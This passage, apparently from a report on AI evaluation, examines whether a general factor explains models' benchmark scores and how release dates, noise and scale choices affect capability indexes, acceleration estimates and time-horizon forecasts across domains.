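Other studies find a larger first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used the WILD dataset.

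| Study | Share of the first component or factor | Number that beat random data |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham, benchmarks behind the ECI | About 50% | One, with a second borderline |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation*, WILD | Almost 70% | Up to three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 10 benchmarks | 75% | One |
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks | 79% | One |
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks | 90% | One |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the usual range for people taking cognitive tests. The general factor is therefore probably at least as strong among AI models as among people, but its size depends a lot on the data. If *K* benchmarks have an average correlation of *r*, the first component's share is roughly *r* + (1 − *r*) / *K*. Epoch's average correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks would imply a share of about 75%, well above the half that Burnham found, even though both analyses use Epoch's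 data.

Models can be jagged even when their scores have a dominant first component. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in clock reading. The correlation is 1 and a single component explains all the variation, but every model scores 50 points lower in clock reading. Component analysis compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure jaggedness, which is a difference between their profiles and that of people. The example therefore contradicts the argument by the ADeLe Team, whose method appears below, that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged.

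### One ability or many

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities. Developers must work on each one, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things.

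Scores alone are barely enough to tell a gain in one general ability from separate gains in several. If a new model gains 10 points each in mathematics, coding and vision, the table of scores is the same whether the developer improved one general ability or three teams each improved one specific ability.

Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, since they would hardly need such data if one ability determined performance on every task. But he notes that training on this data could also improve performance on other tasks, so the spending isn't conclusive.

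A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual task that developers had not trained for. If scores on it still correlated strongly with general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. Epoch AI now publishes a possible candidate, based on the game Earthborne Rangers, and plots each model's score beside the score the ECI predicts to show which models do better or worse than expected. Burnham sees two obstacles to this kind of test. Outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure a task is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models fail also attract more attention, which makes the known examples unrepresentative.

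Whether one number describes the models matters most for domains that nobody has tested. If performance reflects a general ability, a model with a high aggregate score would probably do well in those domains too. If it depends on what developers choose to work on, the model would do well only if its developer had worked on that domain or a similar one. The evidence fits a mixture of these extremes, in which some improvement carries over between domains, but not enough to make testing unnecessary.

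### Why pooling years inflates the correlation

Most of these studies combine models from several years. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each subject, and that the average score in both subjects rises from 30 in 2024 to 70 in 2026. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from the two years, the correlation is 0.94, because the newer models score much higher in both subjects. The pooled figure is correct for comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models from 2026.

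Epoch acknowledges this problem. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will fall in a similar order on almost any test.

One correction is to predict each benchmark score from the model's release date and analyse only how far the model falls above or below that prediction. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, this reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date cut that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so its size is very uncertain.

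Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, largely reflected the number of parameters. When Kearns modelled size separately, that factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted results on new benchmarks better than existing size-based methods did.

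These corrections also remove real progress, since newer and larger models are mostly better. A report on progress over several years should therefore leave the trend in, while one that compares current models should remove it or use only models released within a few months of each other.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that it has. He divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four older benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). For the two periods with enough data, he also ran the analysis with a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

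| Period | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| After September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

The fall from 92% to 64% depends on the last period, which has only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, so we can't conclude from the 64% that the general factor shrank. Krakauer acknowledges that this period has too few models for a statistical test and that the result is only descriptive.

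The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better supported, but it still comes from comparing two different groups of seven models. Those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, so chance could account for much of the difference.

According to Krakauer, correlations fell because developers began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. Saturation could also have lowered them. GSM8K was already close to saturation in 2023, and noise makes up more of the differences between models on a saturated benchmark. Repeating the analysis with dozens of recent models on unsaturated benchmarks would help to separate the two explanations.

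He also removed the first component from all 19 models' scores and examined what was left. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He suggests that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the method itself produces a negative average. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as these do, each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

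The exceptions were MATH and GPQA Diamond, which still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. These pairings suggest a real difference between hard reasoning and more routine problem solving.

### How much of a ranking is noise

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more data: over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including answers to individual questions. They compared six ways in which the answers might be related and preferred one with a general factor, *g*, and a separate factor for each benchmark, $s_k$:

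$$\text{performance on benchmark } k \approx g + s_k + \text{noise}$$

They tested these structures on answers they had held back, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The general factor alone scored 0.90, and adding the benchmark factors raised this to 0.95. One number therefore predicts most of the pattern, but each benchmark also measures something specific to it.

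A benchmark may not measure what it is named for. Some of the more flexible structures fitted well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

Hardy and colleagues then divided the variation in scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, and the contributor who submitted the model for about 9%. Model architecture accounted for 4% and the type of tuning for 2%. Part of the contributor's share reflects real differences in model quality, because some contributors use better training data and methods.

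Re-ranking the models by the general factor, while controlling for these influences, left about 90% of the top tenth in place, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Part of this reshuffling occurs because the new ranking counts only general ability, so a model that led because it excelled at one benchmark would drop. Even so, small differences at the top of a leaderboard are poor evidence that one model is more capable than another.

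The study also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, was associated with much higher values on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. It was also associated with lower values on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The data are observational, so the tuning may not have caused either difference, and the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

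### Starting from the tasks instead

Component analysis can only detect abilities on which models differ. The ADeLe Team points out that an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, produces no variation and therefore no component. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, so comparing the two would not reveal that weakness.

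ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", avoids this problem by starting from what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, introduced the method, which Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes as a collaboration with Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València. A language model used written rubrics to rate how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of several sciences, from 0 (none) to 5 and above, and people checked a sample. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the rated collection contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of nearly 290,000 ratings.

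To find a model's level on one dimension, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much of that dimension as of any other. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. The model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model answered 80% of questions correctly at level 3 of logical reasoning, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its level would be 4. Unlike an ECI, this value doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison.

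The method can still confuse one ability with another. If a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology, a model that fails because it lacks the biology will lose credit in mathematics. The collection has few questions with some combinations of demands, which makes the abilities harder to tell apart.

For 15 models, the profiles predicted success on individual questions from unfamiliar tasks with scores between 0.73 and 0.85, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above. These scores are well above guessing but leave many errors. The ADeLe Team also compared what 14 benchmarks are said to test with what their questions demand. Nine measured none of the dimensions they are said to test, and the highest overlap between claimed and measured dimensions was 40%. Report writers who use one benchmark to represent a domain should therefore check what its questions require.

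Profiles of 21 models, plotted by release date, show progress on all 18 dimensions, which are combined into ten groups. The best models' levels rose roughly in a straight line in nearly every group, with no sign of a plateau. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, these models passed the level of good 13- to 14-year-old students in all seven groups where a comparison was possible. The trends fit either of Burnham's explanations, since they show only that the abilities rose together. The profiles also leave out Claude models, images and work with tools. No question is rated above 5, so levels above 5 are extrapolated.

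*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed profile within one domain, estimating 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. Nineteen abilities had enough questions on all three of the paper's benchmarks, and for 14 of these, the estimates from every pair of benchmarks agreed at least moderately. But the estimates would also agree if some models were better than others at all mathematics. Showing that algebra is a separate ability would require the algebra estimates from two benchmarks to agree more closely with each other than with the estimates for geometry.

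*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the one-number approach by giving each model four values rather than a full profile.

### A test for one domain

Zhu tested whether an aggregate can stand in for a particular domain by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. For four benchmarks of economically valuable work, the average of the remaining eleven explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, although methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. So the other benchmarks probably contained useful information that their average missed, even though only one factor had beaten random data.

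The main test is whether the variation the aggregate leaves unexplained is larger than noise. For a single domain, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose models released close together, and calculate their aggregate scores without the domain in question. Otherwise the domain would help to predict itself.
2. Fit a line that predicts the domain score from the aggregate, and find the standard deviation of the errors, $s_{\text{error}}$.
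3. Estimate how much the domain scores would vary through noise alone, $s_{\text{noise}}$, from repeated runs or the number of questions.
4. Subtract the noise:

$$s_{\text{domain}} = \sqrt{s_{\text{error}}^2 - s_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Suppose 20 models score around 60% on a cybersecurity test with 200 questions, and predictions of those scores from the aggregate have a typical error of 8 points. A score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, which leaves about 7.2 points (√(8² − 3.5²)) for real differences in cybersecurity. With 20 models, noise alone would push the typical error above 4.4 points only about one time in twenty. The aggregate therefore can't replace the cybersecurity score, and the report should give that score separately.

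If the typical error had been 4 points, noise could have explained it, but that would support using the aggregate only if the test was precise enough to detect a difference that mattered. With 30 questions, the standard error would be 8.9 points, so even an error of 8 points would look like noise. The noise estimate should also account for uncertainty in the aggregate and differences in harness. Otherwise, their effects will look like effects of the domain.

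The result applies only to models like those in the sample. A developer can break the relationship by specialising, as the Claude component suggests, so the test needs repeating as new models appear.

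## Forecasting from an aggregate and from separate domains

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so researchers use indexes such as the ECI to forecast AI progress and to look for changes in its pace.

### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues take the models that set a record when they came out and fit a trend line with one bend. The fit determines where the bend goes. They then divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it, and count a ratio above 2 as an acceleration.

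In their data, which run to late 2025, the bend falls in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the bend and 0.689 per year after it, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points. The ratio is 1.95, which narrowly misses their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of pace within two to three months. But when the pace had not changed, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real acceleration had a 20% chance of happening in a given period, and the method always caught it, about 40% of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. In a summary, they also point out that real accelerations may be gradual, while their method is designed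 to detect one sudden change.

Epoch AI later extended the ECI back to December 2021 and found a similar acceleration, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It warns that ECI values from before 2023 are very uncertain. Those values cover nearly half of the period before April 2024, so the slower rate is less reliable. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, but Epoch AI dates this to October 2024.

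Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more thorough test. Epoch used eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than checking which curve fits the past best, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

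Epoch AI applied this test to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. Progress had accelerated on the first three, and the best forecasts for them used two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch reports that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

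The jump may also explain why the bend in the ECI comes five months before the first reasoning models. A trend line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores that follow.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. The acceleration may therefore have happened mainly in those domains, and forecasting similar acceleration in nursing or management would require evidence from those fields.

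### Anthropic's comparison of slopes

Anthropic compares slopes on its own version of the ECI in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

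METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, reports the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

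Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae notes. A slow starting period makes any later acceleration look bigger.

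Distinguishing a faster trend from a single jump is harder still. thezvi says that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The unreleased models count against this view. In an invented example, an index that has been rising by 14 points a year rises by 21 the next year. Counting that year, the three-year gain will be 49 points if this was a one-off jump of 7 points, and 63 if the pace has risen to 21 points a year. Both explanations fit the first year equally well, but their forecasts for the third year differ by 14 points, which is a year's progress at the old pace.

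Comparing slopes also can't show what caused the speed-up. METR used other evidence, including interviews and data on computing power, and concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

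### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast extends the past trend in the aggregate score. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and projected that rate forward three years to October 2028. The rate is equivalent to about 13 ECI points a year. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, the best models would reach about 161 by June 2026. Epoch's value for Claude Fable 5, released that month, is 162.5, with an interval that includes 161. The forecast has been close so far, though ten months is a short test.

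An earlier forecast would have been slightly less accurate. Ho and colleagues calculated that someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive. They chose that date as a hard case.

The line doesn't show what drives progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that even if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms and data would add about 0.3 units (about 7 ECI points) a year, roughly half the current pace. The plausible range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units. A forecaster who expects a shortage of chips or electricity should therefore use a lower rate than the historical one, and one who expects AI to speed up research should use a higher rate.

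Converting the forecast into a time horizon makes it sound more precise than it is. Ho and colleagues convert their 2028 forecast of about 4.4 units into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula is exponential, so an error of 0.1 units changes the horizon by about 45%. They also fitted the formula only to models with horizons of a few hours or less.

### Whether a point is a real unit

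All these calculations assume that equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability. Lizka (2026) objects in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural unit, so they can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. In her example, a model suddenly solves 60 more of the 300 problems in FrontierMath's original three tiers, a gain of 20 percentage points. This could be a large advance in mathematics, or the model may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

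Lizka doubts that combining benchmarks would average out such accidents, because benchmarks resemble one another. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, applies the objection to the ECI. The ECI converts scores into capability with an S-shaped curve. Epoch assumes that this curve differs between benchmarks only in position and steepness, and that assumption determines the distances between models. Other curves fit the scores about as well. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve.

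Choosing different anchors moves the zero or changes the size of a point, which leaves the ratio of two slopes the same. Stretching only part of the scale can change that ratio. If the best models gained 8 points a year up to an ECI of 130 and 15 points a year after that, counting each point below 130 as 1.9 points would remove the acceleration without changing the ranking of the models. The predicted scores would also stay the same if each benchmark's curve were adjusted to match.

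Lewis also suggests that the acceleration of 2024 may come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. On average, their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. METR's task collection may have a similar problem. Its easiest quarter consists mainly of very short software actions and the rest mainly of longer tasks, and scores began to rise faster around when models moved from the first group to the second. If the ECI and the time horizon do share this flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But Lewis calls his analysis far from conclusive, and the same pattern would appear if progress had accelerated and the index had measured it correctly.

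Lizka trusts time horizons more because they have a natural unit, minutes, but they still don't measure capability directly. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would be bigger than all previous AI progress. Measured in doublings, the step is only 1.3 out of many. He suspects that the exponential growth has more to do with people than with AI, since the time a person needs rises very quickly as a task gets harder for them.

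In reply to these posts, one reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another compared the problem to measuring temperature, where scientists also took a long time to settle on a scale, and recommended testing how well the available measurements predict the outcomes people need. A reader of Lizka's post suggested ADeLe's scales of task demands as a better unit, though whether the steps on those scales are equal depends on how the rubrics define each level.

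Lewis prefers economic measures such as revenue because people already know why they matter. Trends in familiar measures don't necessarily continue, though. According to one reply, extending Anthropic's revenue trend would make the company as large as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

The objection is strongest against claims such as "AI is improving twice as fast". It is safer to say that the best models' ECI has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8. The objection matters much less for lags between models. If an open model reaches a score seven months after the best closed model did, the lag is seven months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The prediction tests in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* are useful regardless of what a point means, because they measure how well past values of an index predict later ones.

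### How steady progress can look sudden

Even if capability rises steadily, scores in a single domain may not. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 145.4, which are Epoch's values for ARC-AGI, the ECI equation gives these scores:

| Capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 120 | about 0.5% |
| 130 | about 4% |
| 140 | about 25% |
| 150 | about 72% |

Each step in capability is 10 points, but the score rises by about 3 percentage points in the first step, 21 in the second and 47 in the third. If capability rises by 10 points a year, someone who expects each year's gain to repeat will forecast about 7% for the third year, when the score will be 25%. They will then forecast 46% for the fourth year, when the score will be 72%, and 119% for the fifth, which is impossible.

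Converting scores to odds reveals the steady trend, because each step multiplies the odds of success by about 8. But this requires a score above zero. On a test with 100 questions, a model with an expected score of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of getting none right. Before the steep part of the curve, a forecaster can't tell from such a test whether the next model will score 4% or zero again.

This problem is central to the dispute over emergent abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used this term for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that one can't predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

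Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps in models' abilities came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit this rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. Scoring only the whole answer makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, while counting correct digits shows gradual improvement. When the three researchers gave partial credit or tested models on more questions, many of the jumps became smooth.

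Later work partly supports both sides. In 2024, Du and colleagues compared models by their error in predicting text during training rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until this error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That year, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave models extra practice on the relevant kind of task before testing them, and the apparent jumps gradually disappeared. Some of the suddenness therefore comes from strict scoring and some from unfamiliarity with the task, but a few abilities may have real thresholds.

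A jump in a score can matter to users even if the scoring method causes it. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with four of five digits right. A report should track both a strict score, which reflects usefulness, and a partial-credit score, which gives earlier warning.

An aggregate can help forecast progress in domains where scores are still near zero. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 165, a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 4%. If the highest ECI rises by 14 points a year, the best model a year later should score about 45%. Such a rise could not be predicted from the benchmark's past scores alone. However, the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of benchmarks with near-zero scores, so these forecasts are likely to predict gains later than they occur. Ho and colleagues also advise checking that a benchmark follows the general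 trend before using the aggregate to forecast it.

### Time horizons in separate domains

The alternative is to forecast each domain from its own series. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time horizon beyond software. METR took nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people need for the tasks and find published scores for many models. It used this equation, with a separate method for self-driving:

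$$P(\text{success}) = c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour, a slope of 0.6 and no guessing, a model succeeds at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

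METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope when it had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks. When it had only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average for its own software tasks. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated horizon can be far off. If every task takes 30 minutes and a model succeeds at 80% of them, a slope of 0.6 implies a horizon of about 149 minutes, but a slope of 1.2 implies only 67 minutes.

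| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None |

Computer use was about two years behind the first group. Its horizon was 50 times shorter, a gap of 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling. Part of the gap may come from the tools. In OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

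The method failed on videos because longer videos were barely harder for the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o mini on another benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. The length of those parts made no clear difference either. A question about a long video may need only a few steps to answer, so the video's length is a poor measure of difficulty.

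METR recommends reporting a plain percentage when task length is only weakly related to difficulty. Other apparent measures of difficulty can also be unreliable. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

Every domain with a usable trend showed exponential or faster growth. But many of the task lengths were rough estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on the questions, and for another he estimated how long contestants should spend on each question. METR also acknowledges that people may build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon, which would leave slow domains out of the comparison.

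The horizons are now out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now says that horizons across all economically valuable work will probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Since May 2026 it has also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even a reliable 8-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do a professional's day of work, because the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares them with work for a newcomer who doesn't know the project.

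Rounded figures from the 2025 study illustrate why an average horizon is a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose that the horizon is 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for computer use, and that both double every four months. The time to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

$$\text{months} = 4 \times \log_2\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}$$

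| | Horizon now | Months until 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100 minutes | 9 |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 32 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 14 minutes | 20 |

The geometric mean reaches 8 hours after 20 months. By then, the programming horizon will be about 57 hours and the computer-use horizon just over one hour, so the forecast is 11 months too late for programming and 11 months too early for computer use. Using the arithmetic mean, 51 minutes, would shorten the forecast to 13 months, even though the models are the same.

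A small difference in doubling time also matters more for the domain that is further behind. If the doubling time in both domains were six months instead of four, programming would reach 8 hours about 5 months later and computer use 16 months later. Forecasting a weak domain requires a good estimate of its own rate, but the estimate from METR's data was poor because OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind.

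### Four axes and human levels

A four-axis version of the ECI, published in September 2026, is a compromise between a single score and many separate trends. It also includes human performance levels, from average people to committees of experts, so it can be used to forecast when models will reach a given human level. The single-score ECI can't be used this way.

A single ability scale can't describe both people and models, because whoever ranked higher on it should do better on both ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond. Graduates in science and technical subjects score 98% on ARC-AGI's puzzles. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, which have four options each, highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly below chance, while the best model scores 94.6%. Many models show the opposite pattern from people, scoring high on science questions and low on puzzles.

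The four-axis index gives each test-taker *m* four abilities, $\theta_{m1}$ to $\theta_{m4}$. Each benchmark *b* has a weight $\lambda$ for each ability, a difficulty $d_b$ and a fixed score for guessing $c_b$:

$$\text{expected score}=c_b+\frac{1-c_b}{1+e^{-(\lambda_{b1}\theta_{m1}+\lambda_{b2}\theta_{m2}+\lambda_{b3}\theta_{m3}+\lambda_{b4}\theta_{m4}-d_b)}}$$

In a simplified example, a person has an ability of 2 in puzzles and −1 in science, and a model has the reverse. If each test draws on one ability with a weight of 2, and difficulty and guessing are zero, the person scores 98% in puzzles and 12% in science, while the model scores 12% and 98%. A single ability score for each couldn't reproduce this pattern.

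The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly. The fluid intelligence axis consists mainly of abstract and visual puzzles, and the agentic capabilities axis consists mainly of long tasks such as software projects. The other two axes are scientific knowledge and reasoning, and older question-answering tests. To forecast each axis, the researchers extended the recent rate of progress of its record-setting models, measured over a year and a half. They repeated the whole fit ten times. Six runs agreed with one another, and the other four differed from them.

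| Axis | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Models are above average people and reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 | Models are still below average people |
| Agentic capabilities | Models reach skilled generalists at about the end of August 2026 and pass committees of experts by mid-2027 | Models will soon have passed every human level |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Models have probably passed every human level | Human levels hardly change |
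| Older question answering | No forecast | No forecast |

Both groups of runs explain the scores equally well, so the six-to-four split does not justify giving the first group a 60% probability. The groups differ mainly in where they place people, especially on the agentic axis, where the human levels depend on only a few measurements. Better human baselines would probably improve these forecasts more than additional AI benchmark results would. Even within the six runs, the 95% intervals for some dates extend several years further, to as late as 2035.

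Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. This was too little data to determine a single set of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. Experts must be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and each new model in a family will probably be better than the last, with larger gains expected after longer gaps. The second assumption helps with models that have few scores, but it also builds some steady progress into the data that the researchers then extrapolate. They limit this problem by mainly using models whose abilities they could estimate well.

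The names of the axes can also be misleading. Every model since 2023 scores above all the human levels on the science axis, although nobody would say the 2023 models were better scientists than experts. On WMDP Chemistry, one of the tests that define this axis, experts with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers infer that the axis rewards broad recall more than the ability to do science. The date when models passed people on this axis is therefore a poor basis for forecasting when they will be able to replace scientists.

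People appear to be ahead on the older question-answering axis only because nobody has run those tests on recent models. The researchers sensibly left that axis out of the forecasts.

### Work that needs every skill

AI can do work that needs several skills only once it is good enough at all of them. In the example with two horizons, a job that requires 8-hour horizons in both programming and computer use becomes possible after 32 months. If the doubling time for programming fell from four months to two, the geometric mean would reach 8 hours after 14 months instead of 20, but the forecast for the job would still be 32 months because computer use would not improve any faster.

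METR also argues that the date when AI research or the economy is automated depends on the last skills to be automated. Its data covered few domains with short time horizons, so it could not say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. A domain that delays valuable work may attract more investment and improve faster, in which case extrapolating its current trend would give a date that is too late.

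When a job needs several skills, uncertainty pushes the date for the job later than the dates for the individual skills. If three necessary skills each have a 50% chance of being good enough by the end of 2028, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three will be ready by then is only 12.5%. For an even chance of all three, each would need a chance of about 79%. But if the skills always arrive together, the chance for the job is 50%. The general factor found across benchmarks suggests something between these extremes. A forecast for such a job should therefore use the trend in each domain to date each skill, and the correlation between domains to estimate the chance that all the skills will be ready.

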